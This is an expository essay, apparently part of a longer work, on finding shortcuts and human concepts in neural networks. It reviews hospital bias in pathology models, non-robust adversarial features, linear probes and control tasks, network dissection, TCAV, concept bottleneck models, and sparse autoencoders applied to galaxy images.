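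*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) calls the presence of such information in an embedding a prerequisite for a shortcut, but not proof of one. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers use the information by varying how strongly the diagnosis was associated with the hospital in the training data. The five settings ranged from no association to the strongest possible, where a classifier could do well in training by recognising the hospital. The number of training slides stayed the same, and in the test slides the diagnosis was always unrelated to the hospital, so any reliance on the hospital would lower the score.

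Carretero and colleagues ran this test with six foundation models on skin, breast and lung cancer slides. Accuracy generally fell as the association grew stronger. Two models trained on images together with text largely kept their accuracy on one set of breast cancer slides, and their embeddings reflected the hospital less than those of the other four. Training with text may direct a network towards the properties that pathologists describe, but two models are too few to show this. ComBat, a standard correction that removes each hospital's typical shift and spread from the embeddings, worsened the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and classification method.

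*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, reports more encouraging results. It tested seven AI models on slides with deliberately varied stains and scanners, and several performed well, especially when the training included a few slides with varied stains. This fits with the hospital results, because training does little to make a network rely on a stain that doesn't predict the diagnosis. Removing every trace of the hospital could also do harm because, as the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, hospitals also differ in the severity of the cases they see.

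Some shortcuts rely on cues that a doctor checking the scans by eye would not notice. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports that networks could identify sex and race from brain scans. When the training data linked these attributes to Alzheimer's disease, networks trained to diagnose the disease used them as shortcuts.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Adversarial examples, such as the panda mistaken for a gibbon, may exploit invisible patterns of this kind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the added noise changes patterns that help to classify ordinary images. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero, meaning that $f(x)$ tends to have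 the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each image, and non-robust if it does not.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture very slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different, randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. Most of the training set therefore looked mislabelled to a person, since a picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".

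"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a network trained on photographs that had been altered slightly so that another network assigned each one a randomly chosen class, which then became its label. The new network classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every dog picture was altered towards the same wrong class and given that label, and likewise for the other classes, so the visible features consistently indicated the wrong class. The network still got 43.7% right. In the training pictures, only the slight alterations usefully connected the label "cat" with real cats, so ordinary cat photographs must contain similar patterns.

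In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also found a different kind of adversarial example, which fools one network but barely affects four others trained in the same way from different random starts. Networks trained on these examples did roughly no better than guessing on ordinary photographs. These examples rely on quirks of a single network and contain hardly any usable information about the classes. They were common when the alterations were very small, but almost disappeared when larger ones were allowed.

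Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that the invisible patterns, or non-robust features, are useful mainly in supervised learning. They made images that contained only non-robust features and trained networks on them using several methods. On one dataset, a supervised network reached 65% of the accuracy it had with ordinary images, while a self-supervised network that learned by matching altered copies of the same picture reached 7%. With robust features, the supervised network reached 88% and the self-supervised network 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training.

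This shows that the patterns are less generally useful, but not that they are unreal. A self-supervised network may ignore a pattern because the pattern doesn't help with its training task. Ilyas and colleagues' network classified unaltered photographs correctly, which it couldn't have done if the photographs didn't contain the patterns.

### Buckner on artifacts

A pattern that is present and predictive may still not be a property of the thing in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that some non-robust features may be artifacts, a third possibility besides signal and noise that the debate has overlooked. An artifact can be useful for prediction, but it results partly from how an instrument or program processes its input.

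A lens flare, for example, contains information about where the light sources in a photograph are, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the lights. Similarly, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump overshoots next to the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is, but mistaking its height for the signal's would be an error that Votsis would call mistargeting.

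Buckner claims only that nobody had shown which non-robust features are artifacts. Some might be real properties that people can't perceive, like the extra colours that many birds see in each other's feathers. Those would be candidates for Boge's Actually Smart Hans problem. Whether a feature counts as an artifact also depends on what the data is being used for. The line of dead pixels that Dieleman and colleagues' network used is an artifact to someone studying galaxies, but useful information to an engineer checking the camera.

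Buckner proposes working out which network designs produce which kinds of artifact, and then looking for features that appear across very different methods. But if those methods all use the same images, a feature they share can still come from a flaw in the telescope, just as a stable cluster can.

Buckner's last test is intervention. If changing a feature of a protein changes how the protein folds, the feature is probably not an artifact. Astronomers can't change a galaxy, but they can change its image, for example by blurring it or placing the galaxy on a different background. If the network's answer changes with the background, the network is using something other than the galaxy. If the answer stays the same, the feature could still come from processing that affected the galaxy's own pixels.

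## Searching networks for concepts that people supply

Researchers can test whether a network relies on a suspected cue by blurring the input image or changing its background. They can also use labelled examples to search the network's embeddings for a human-defined concept, such as "barred". A successful search is often hard to interpret, because someone who looks only for bars can't find any other concept.

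### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe for bars computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where $z$ is a galaxy's embedding, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers leave the network unchanged and train only $w$ and $b$, using galaxies labelled barred or unbarred. They then check the probe's answers on other galaxies. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Astronomical Images* (2020) applied a linear classifier of this kind to embeddings from a network that had trained without labels. The classifier learned to predict Galaxy Zoo 2 answers from a sample of 183,929 galaxies, leaving out any galaxy with fewer than five votes on the question. Astronomers also use probes to predict quantities such as a galaxy's mass or redshift.

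A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as the embedding. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if an embedding keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang measured this effect with ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

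| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise.

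Control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, can mislead, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presented them as the check on probe accuracy in 2026. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. This objection seems right, because a probe has to recognise a word before it can apply a memorised label, and it gets the word's identity from the embedding.

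Galaxy images have no equivalent of a repeated word, so a control task for them needs a different design. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has one that astronomers could adapt. Its probes predicted which internal states of a language model would succeed when patched in during a test. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the effect of position and removed everything else. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control. The average advantage was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

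Astronomers could shuffle the bar labels among galaxy images with the same apparent size and blur. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that blurred galaxies rarely have the label "barred". If a probe trained on the real labels did better, the embedding would have to contain information about bars that apparent size and blur don't provide.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes on AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself and so couldn't have copied human concepts from its training data. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, defined a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for properties such as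 mobility and king safety. These are measured features, like a galaxy's asymmetry. The team wrote another 116 themselves, including formulas that detect forks and pins.

They took positions from 100,000 human games. For concepts with a continuous range of values, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 layers, which have 16,384 values each, and at many points in a million-step training run. To limit memorising, they used a penalty that kept most of each probe's weights at zero.

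They also ran two controls, one in which the probe had to predict random numbers and one in which it received the raw board instead of an embedding. The second control is important because Stockfish can calculate its concepts from the board, so the input already contains the information. A layer can make that information easier to extract with a linear formula, but it can't add to it.

McGrath and colleagues found that probes predicted many concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's internal layers than from the board. A second training run gave very similar results. Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves also changed rapidly. The team then used the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. Early in training, the value of the pieces on the board was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became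 important only later.

This is good evidence that networks can arrive at human concepts without human labels. The result may owe as much to chess as to networks, since players developed these concepts because they help to win, and AlphaZero trained to predict who would win. The overlap with human concepts was also incomplete, because the probes couldn't fully reconstruct them. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only that a concept correlates with an embedding, not that it causes AlphaZero's moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked, and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

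### Object detectors in networks trained on scenes

A probe combines many neurons, but researchers have also looked for single units that match a concept. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs with labels for 205 types of scene, such as "bedroom". None of the labels named an object. For each unit, the team showed online workers the 60 images that activated it most strongly, with the relevant region marked, and asked them to name a common theme. In a late layer with 256 units, 141 seemed to detect objects, including 15 that responded to buildings and six that responded to different kinds of lamp.

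The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how many types of scene the object helped to identify (0.84) than with how often it appeared in photographs (0.54). The scene labels had therefore influenced which objects the network learned, even though nobody had labelled the objects.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, automated the search with a method called network dissection. For each unit, they found the level of activity that it exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the test images. A separate program marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. If $A$ is the set of positions where the unit is above its threshold and $C$ is the set where the concept appears, the match is

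$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|},$$

which stands for "intersection over union". For example, if $A$ has 10 positions, $C$ has 20 and they share 6, the score is 6/24 = 0.25. Each unit gets the label of its best-matching concept, and the team's summary of matches leaves out scores below 0.04.

Bau and colleagues applied this method to a network trained on 365 types of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 types of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched airplanes with a score of only 0.09. But when they tested that unit on a different collection of photographs, its activity alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

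In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben considers the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples in an earlier version of the method scored only about 0.30. Scores are low partly because of the formula. In the 2020 version, a unit's region covers 1% of all positions, so if a concept covers 10% of them, the score can't exceed 0.1 even when the whole region falls on the concept. A low score can also mean that the unit often responds to other things, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

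Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed that a unit's strongest responses can be misleading. In one network, 59 of the 60 images that most activated a certain unit showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the image collection, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. When the activation threshold was low enough to include most of the monarchs, over 99% of the images above it weren't monarchs.

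The 99% figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs made up fewer than 1 in 500 of the roughly 720,000 images. A unit that responded to only one in ten of the other images would still produce about 58 false alarms for every monarch. Even so, Gale and colleagues seem right that "butterfly detector" is the wrong name for a unit that misses so many monarchs at one threshold and responds to so much else at another. They suggest that it responds to some unknown property more common in monarchs.

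Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found that single units match human concepts better than a random set of directions that carries the same information.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether the network used its units by setting some of them to zero. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy across all types of scene barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The network therefore relies on a small group of units to recognise ski resorts. It is less certain that these units matter because they detect snow or trees, since the team chose them for their effect on ski resort accuracy rather than for their labels.

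### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV), a method that measures how a concept affects a network's output without removing anything. An analyst collects images that show the concept and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate their embeddings. The concept vector, $v$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the images that show the concept.

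Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and we want to know whether bars affect a network's output for "disk". Embeddings of barred galaxies average (4, 5), those of random galaxies average (1, 1), and both groups spread out equally in every direction. The concept vector then points along the difference between the averages, (3, 4). Scaling it to a length of 1 gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8).

For each galaxy in the class "disk", the analyst calculates the gradient, which measures how quickly the "disk" output rises as each number in the embedding increases. The analyst then multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of $v$ and adds the products to get the galaxy's sensitivity to the concept.

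| Disk galaxy | Gradient of the "disk" output | Sensitivity to "barred" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| B | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |

The TCAV score is the share of examples in the class with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class examples with } S > 0}{\text{number of class examples}} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

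A small step towards "barred" would therefore raise the "disk" output for three of the four galaxies. The score ignores the size of the effect, so A and B count equally. It also isn't very informative for a layer that feeds directly into a weighted sum, because the gradient is then the same for every galaxy and the score can only be 0 or 1.

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

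They tested the method in a case where they could check what the networks relied on. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then measured how much each network depended on the captions by testing it on photographs without them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The team also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a network's answer, and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

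Kim and colleagues studied a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1 (mild), the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This was consistent with the network's mistakes, since it often graded mild cases as moderate.

### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers can also build concepts into a network instead of searching for them after training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts values for a list of named concepts from an image, then predicts the final answer from those values alone. For galaxies, the first stage might give values for "bar", "ring" and "tightly wound arms", and the second might use them to predict the galaxy's type in de Vaucouleurs's system. An astronomer who disagreed with the value for "bar" could correct it and see how the predicted type changed. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the name to Koh and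 others in 2020, and the idea to work from 2009.

These models need concept labels, which are expensive, and they often predict less accurately than ordinary networks. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) reports that newer versions get their labels automatically from models such as CLIP, which matches images with text, but these labels can be unreliable. Labels from people can also fail to match an image. In a standard collection of bird photographs, people assigned labels for 112 concepts to species rather than to individual images. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had to leave out photographs in which the labelled parts of the bird weren't visible, for example because it had turned away.

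The models can also leak, letting information other than the named concepts through the bottleneck. Suppose the value for "bar" is 0.9 for barred galaxies with tight arms and 0.7 for barred galaxies with loose arms. Both values correctly indicate a bar, but the second stage can use the difference to tell how tight the arms are. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurately predicted concepts can leak in this way. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a component that predicts a concept may also encode other information, and proposes penalizing that additional information during training.

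*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses leakage about the final answer as

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $\hat{C}$ is the model's value for a concept, $C$ is the true value and $Y$ is the final answer. The "bar" value would leak if it revealed more about a galaxy's type than knowing whether the galaxy really has a bar.

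*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage in two ways. It first shuffles the concepts so that they lose their meaning. A model that depends on their meaning should then do no better than guessing, or 10% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It also replaces the model's concept values with the true ones, which should not lower accuracy if the second stage uses only the concepts. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a common design that doesn't need human concept labels leaked strongly.

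A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a model's concept values revealed about the answer than the true concept values did. The scores were 0.052 for the standard design, 0.098 and 0.108 for two others, and 0.002 for a fourth, each trained once. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

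### What a set of examples leaves open

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz distinguishes a concept's meaning from its extension, which is everything the concept applies to. Räz thinks the methods for finding concepts in trained networks share a weakness, because analysts specify or recognise a concept through a limited set of examples, and the same examples can fit several meanings.

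Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the images, a vector for "basketball" might really be a vector for "orange". Similarly, Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of "CEOs" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pictures of pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because the CEOs wore suits. A vector for "barred" could likewise point partly towards large, sharp images, because those are the ones in which volunteers can see bars.

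Network dissection has this problem even though it uses a long list of concepts. Räz compares it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation on a list may be false if the true one isn't on the list. A unit that responds to images of airplanes might be detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars, but if the list doesn't include shiny tubes, the unit gets the label "airplane".

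Exact formulas, such as those from Stockfish, define a concept more precisely. But a probe still learns from a sample of positions, so if two concepts nearly always agree in human games, it may learn either one. People can also change a concept while keeping its name. *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) notes that Galaxy Zoo DECaLS revised the questions about bulges, spiral arms and interactions between galaxies. Probes for "bulge size" trained on labels from different rounds of the project may therefore detect slightly different things.

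Räz proposes two remedies. The first is to combine several imperfect methods and have more confidence in a concept if they all find it. As with Buckner's similar proposal, this works only if the methods don't share a source of error, such as a set of barred galaxies that all happen to be large.

The second remedy is synthetic data, in which researchers control and label the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes. Astronomers could make pairs of artificial galaxies that are identical except for a bar. A direction that separated them couldn't depend on size, colour or blur. This seems the better remedy because it removes the competing meanings, whereas using different methods may not expose them. Astronomers would still have to check the direction on real galaxies, since artificial bars may lack the dust and star clusters of real ones.

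### When does a network have a concept?

Decoding "barred" from an embedding with a probe doesn't show that the network has the concept, since the pixels contain the same information and don't have concepts. A probe can also pass, even with a control task, by using a direction that the final layer ignores. Failure isn't conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

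Freiesleben complains that researchers rarely define what they mean by representing a concept, and so offer "anecdotal evidence" instead of testable hypotheses. He proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept:

- the part is active when the model receives examples of the concept, and
- removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

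Probes and network dissection test only the first condition. TCAV comes closer to testing the second, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes to the embedding. Bau and colleagues tested the second more directly by setting units to zero. The hospital experiments with pathology models also distinguished what the embeddings contained from what the classifiers relied on.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that people don't use, but don't store the human ones in single units. In experiments he cites, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average. The ski-resort result is compatible with this view, since accuracy fell nearly to chance only after 20 units were removed. His conditions also allow a group of units or a direction to represent a concept.

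Freiesleben says that Räz finds the evidence for concepts in single units compelling, but this overstates Räz's position. Räz accepts that networks can learn relations between concepts, such as that airplanes are found in hangars, but writes that concepts are spread over many neurons and that current methods for detecting them are unreliable.

For galaxies, a testable claim might be that one direction in Zoobot's embedding represents "barred". If so, the direction should separate barred from unbarred galaxies of the same size and blur, including in images from a telescope that wasn't used to find it. Erasing it should ruin the network's predictions of bar votes but leave its predictions about bulges mostly intact. If either test failed, the claim would be wrong or would need narrowing.

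## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need anyone to supply a concept first, unlike probes, concept vectors and network dissection. It is a small second network that trains on the embeddings of the network under study and rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. People look at what the directions respond to only after training.

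### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version. An encoder turns an embedding $x$ into a list of feature values $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

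Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are constants. The list $z$ is usually much longer than the embedding, but most of its entries are zero. Training reduces

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt embedding, and the second adds up the feature values, so that using many features costs more. The number $\lambda$ sets how much more.

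As a small example, suppose an SAE has found the three directions that stored a bar, a ring and a dust lane in two neurons. It uses these directions in both the encoder and the decoder, and all its constants are zero. A galaxy has the embedding (0.9, 0.2).

| Feature | Direction | Reading | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| bar | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ring | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.28 | 0 |
| dust lane | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.62 | 0 |

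The rebuilt embedding is 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0), which differs from the original by 0.2 in one entry. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. In a real SAE the rows would have no names, and someone would have to work out that the first one responds to bars.

As a side effect, the penalty makes every value a little too small. If the value for "bar" were 0.85 instead of 0.90, the error would rise slightly to 0.0425, but the penalty would fall to 0.085, for a lower total of 0.1275. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps only the $k$ largest values for each embedding and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the rule by applying it to a whole batch. With $k = 64$ and a batch of 100 galaxies, it keeps the 6,400 largest values in the batch, so a complicated merger can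 use more than 64 features and a plain elliptical fewer.

Low error and few active features don't guarantee that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could rebuild every embedding perfectly with $k = 1$ by having a separate direction for each embedding. Many features in large SAEs also tend to stop responding to any input during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features stopped responding, compared with 7% in a 16-million-feature SAE that used countermeasures and was trained on the language model GPT-4.

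### Comparison with principal component analysis

Researchers often compare SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), which Howie and colleagues applied to their autoencoder's features. PCA's components are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the embeddings vary along them. PCA can't return more components than the embedding has dimensions, and nearly every galaxy has a non-zero value on every component.

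PCA can fail to give each property its own component. Suppose a third of the galaxies have only a bar, a third only a ring and a third only a dust lane, and their embeddings lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The embeddings are equally spread out in every direction in the triangle's plane, so PCA cannot single out any axis there, and it can return only two components for the three properties. An SAE with three features can reconstruct all three corners exactly.

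This example suits the SAE because each galaxy has just one property. PCA does better when the embeddings vary mainly along a few broad trends. It also gives the same components every time, apart from their signs, whereas retraining an SAE can produce different features.

### Features that split or develop gaps

The features an SAE finds depend on how many it can learn. In a larger SAE, a feature for "mathematics" may be replaced by separate ones for algebra and geometry, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". They don't consider this much of a problem, since both features are easy to recognise.

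They were more worried by what they call absorption, which happens when one concept includes another. Every four-armed spiral is a spiral, for example. Suppose that "spiral" and "four arms" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a four-armed spiral's embedding is the sum of the two. An SAE can rebuild this embedding exactly by using both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. It can also use a single feature that points along the sum, at strength √2, or about 1.41. The single feature incurs a smaller penalty, and under a top-k rule it takes up one of the k allowed features instead of two. Training therefore tends to switch the "spiral" feature off for four-armed spirals. An astronomer who looked at the galaxies that activate this feature would see only spirals and wouldn't notice that some were missing.

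Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature was active on most words that start with "S", but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the direction for "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant after they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place.

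Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce absorption by changing the loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild each embedding several times, using a larger share of its features each time:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features and $M$ is a list of sizes (a small extra term revives dead features). The smallest group has no room for a "four-armed spiral" feature, so it does best with a "spiral" feature that covers every spiral. Later groups can add the detail.

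On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It also needed one feature per first letter instead of three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the embeddings (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the design doesn't remove these problems completely.

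### Features from Euclid galaxies

Wu and Walmsley trained a Matryoshka SAE on the embeddings of each of their two networks, the supervised Zoobot and the self-supervised masked autoencoder. The groups of features ranged in size from 64 to 1,024, and on average 64 features were active per galaxy. They focused on the 64 most frequently active features and compared them with the first 64 principal components. The components explained more of the variance, about 90% against 83% for Zoobot and 95% against 90% for the masked autoencoder. This is expected, because no other set of 64 directions can explain more variance than the first 64 principal components.

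Wu and Walmsley calculated each feature's rank correlation with each of 46 Galaxy Zoo labels to see whether the features meant anything to people. A rank correlation is 1 if the feature and the label's vote fraction put the galaxies in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. For each feature, they ignored the signs and kept only the highest value. A feature with correlations of 0.1 for "bar", −0.4 for "smooth" and 0.2 for "edge-on" would score 0.4. The table gives the average scores.

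| Directions | Zoobot, top 5 | Zoobot, top 64 | Masked autoencoder, top 5 | Masked autoencoder, top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.618 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.434 |
| SAE | 0.402 | 0.296 | 0.589 | 0.523 |
| Random features | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

For Zoobot, PCA scored higher than the SAE among the top five features, but the SAE scored higher among the top 64. The first principal component alone reached about 0.87, because it separated smooth galaxies from those with disks or other features. After about 30 components, Wu and Walmsley could no longer interpret them. The SAE's features also matched the labels less well further down the list, with scores close to 0.1 in the last group.

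The strongest correlations all involved the first question in the tree, whether the galaxy is smooth. Leaving that question out lowered the Zoobot scores slightly, but PCA still led among the top five (0.582 against 0.371) and the SAE among the top 64 (0.283 against 0.166).

Some of Zoobot's SAE features showed patterns outside the Galaxy Zoo tree, such as dust lanes in edge-on disks. Astronomers already knew about dust lanes, and Galaxy Zoo 2 offered "dust lane" as an answer for odd-looking galaxies. Zoobot's training included labels from earlier surveys, some of which may have been for dust lanes. The example still shows that an SAE can extract a recognisable pattern without being given that pattern as a target.

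### What the agreement score measures

Keeping the highest of 46 correlations favours high scores. With the 2,378 galaxies in the Zoobot test, a list of random numbers would have an average correlation of about 0.016 with any one label, ignoring the sign, but its best correlation among 46 labels would be several times that. Wu and Walmsley estimated this best value with the formula

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2c)}{n-1}},$$

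where $c$ is the number of labels and $n$ the number of galaxies. Their figure of 0.041 comes from a base-10 logarithm. The formula calls for a natural logarithm, which gives 0.062. This makes little difference, because the SAE and PCA scores are far above both.

A bigger limitation is that these random features are noise unrelated to the galaxies. A random direction in Zoobot's embedding would be a harder test. Zoobot was trained to predict volunteers' answers, so even a random direction would probably correlate with some of them.

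The comparison with PCA also favours the SAE once it includes many features. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another, which limits how many of them can correlate strongly with the same label. The squares of one label's ordinary correlations with all the components can't add up to more than 1, so with 64 components and a single label, the average correlation couldn't exceed √(1/64) = 0.125. The limit is looser with 46 labels and only approximate for rank correlations, but it helps to explain why PCA's average fell so far. An SAE has no such limit, so ten of its features could all respond to smooth galaxies and score well.

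Wu and Walmsley also report that the SAE produced about ten times as many features that agreed with Galaxy Zoo as PCA did, but an SAE usually has more features in total. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) warns that more features mean more chances to match a label, so it sorts every network's features into the same number of groups before comparing them.

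The masked autoencoder's high scores mostly reflect agreement about flaws in the pictures. Its features respond mainly to imaging artifacts, so most of the labels they matched were the ones volunteers use to report a problem or artifact. Its scores also aren't directly comparable with Zoobot's, because its test used 76,061 galaxies instead of 2,378.

In *Re‑envisioning Galaxy Morphology with Sparse Autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the study, Raj interprets the scores as showing that SAE features respond more strongly than PCA features when volunteers report a bar or spiral arms. The averages don't show this, because a feature's score can come from any label, and the strongest matches were with smoothness.

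The score is least useful for discovery, the purpose Wu and Walmsley care about most. A feature for something Galaxy Zoo never asked about should have a low score, but so should a meaningless feature. A new feature could also score well by accident. Dust lanes are easiest to see in edge-on disks, so a dust-lane feature would probably correlate with the "edge-on" label.

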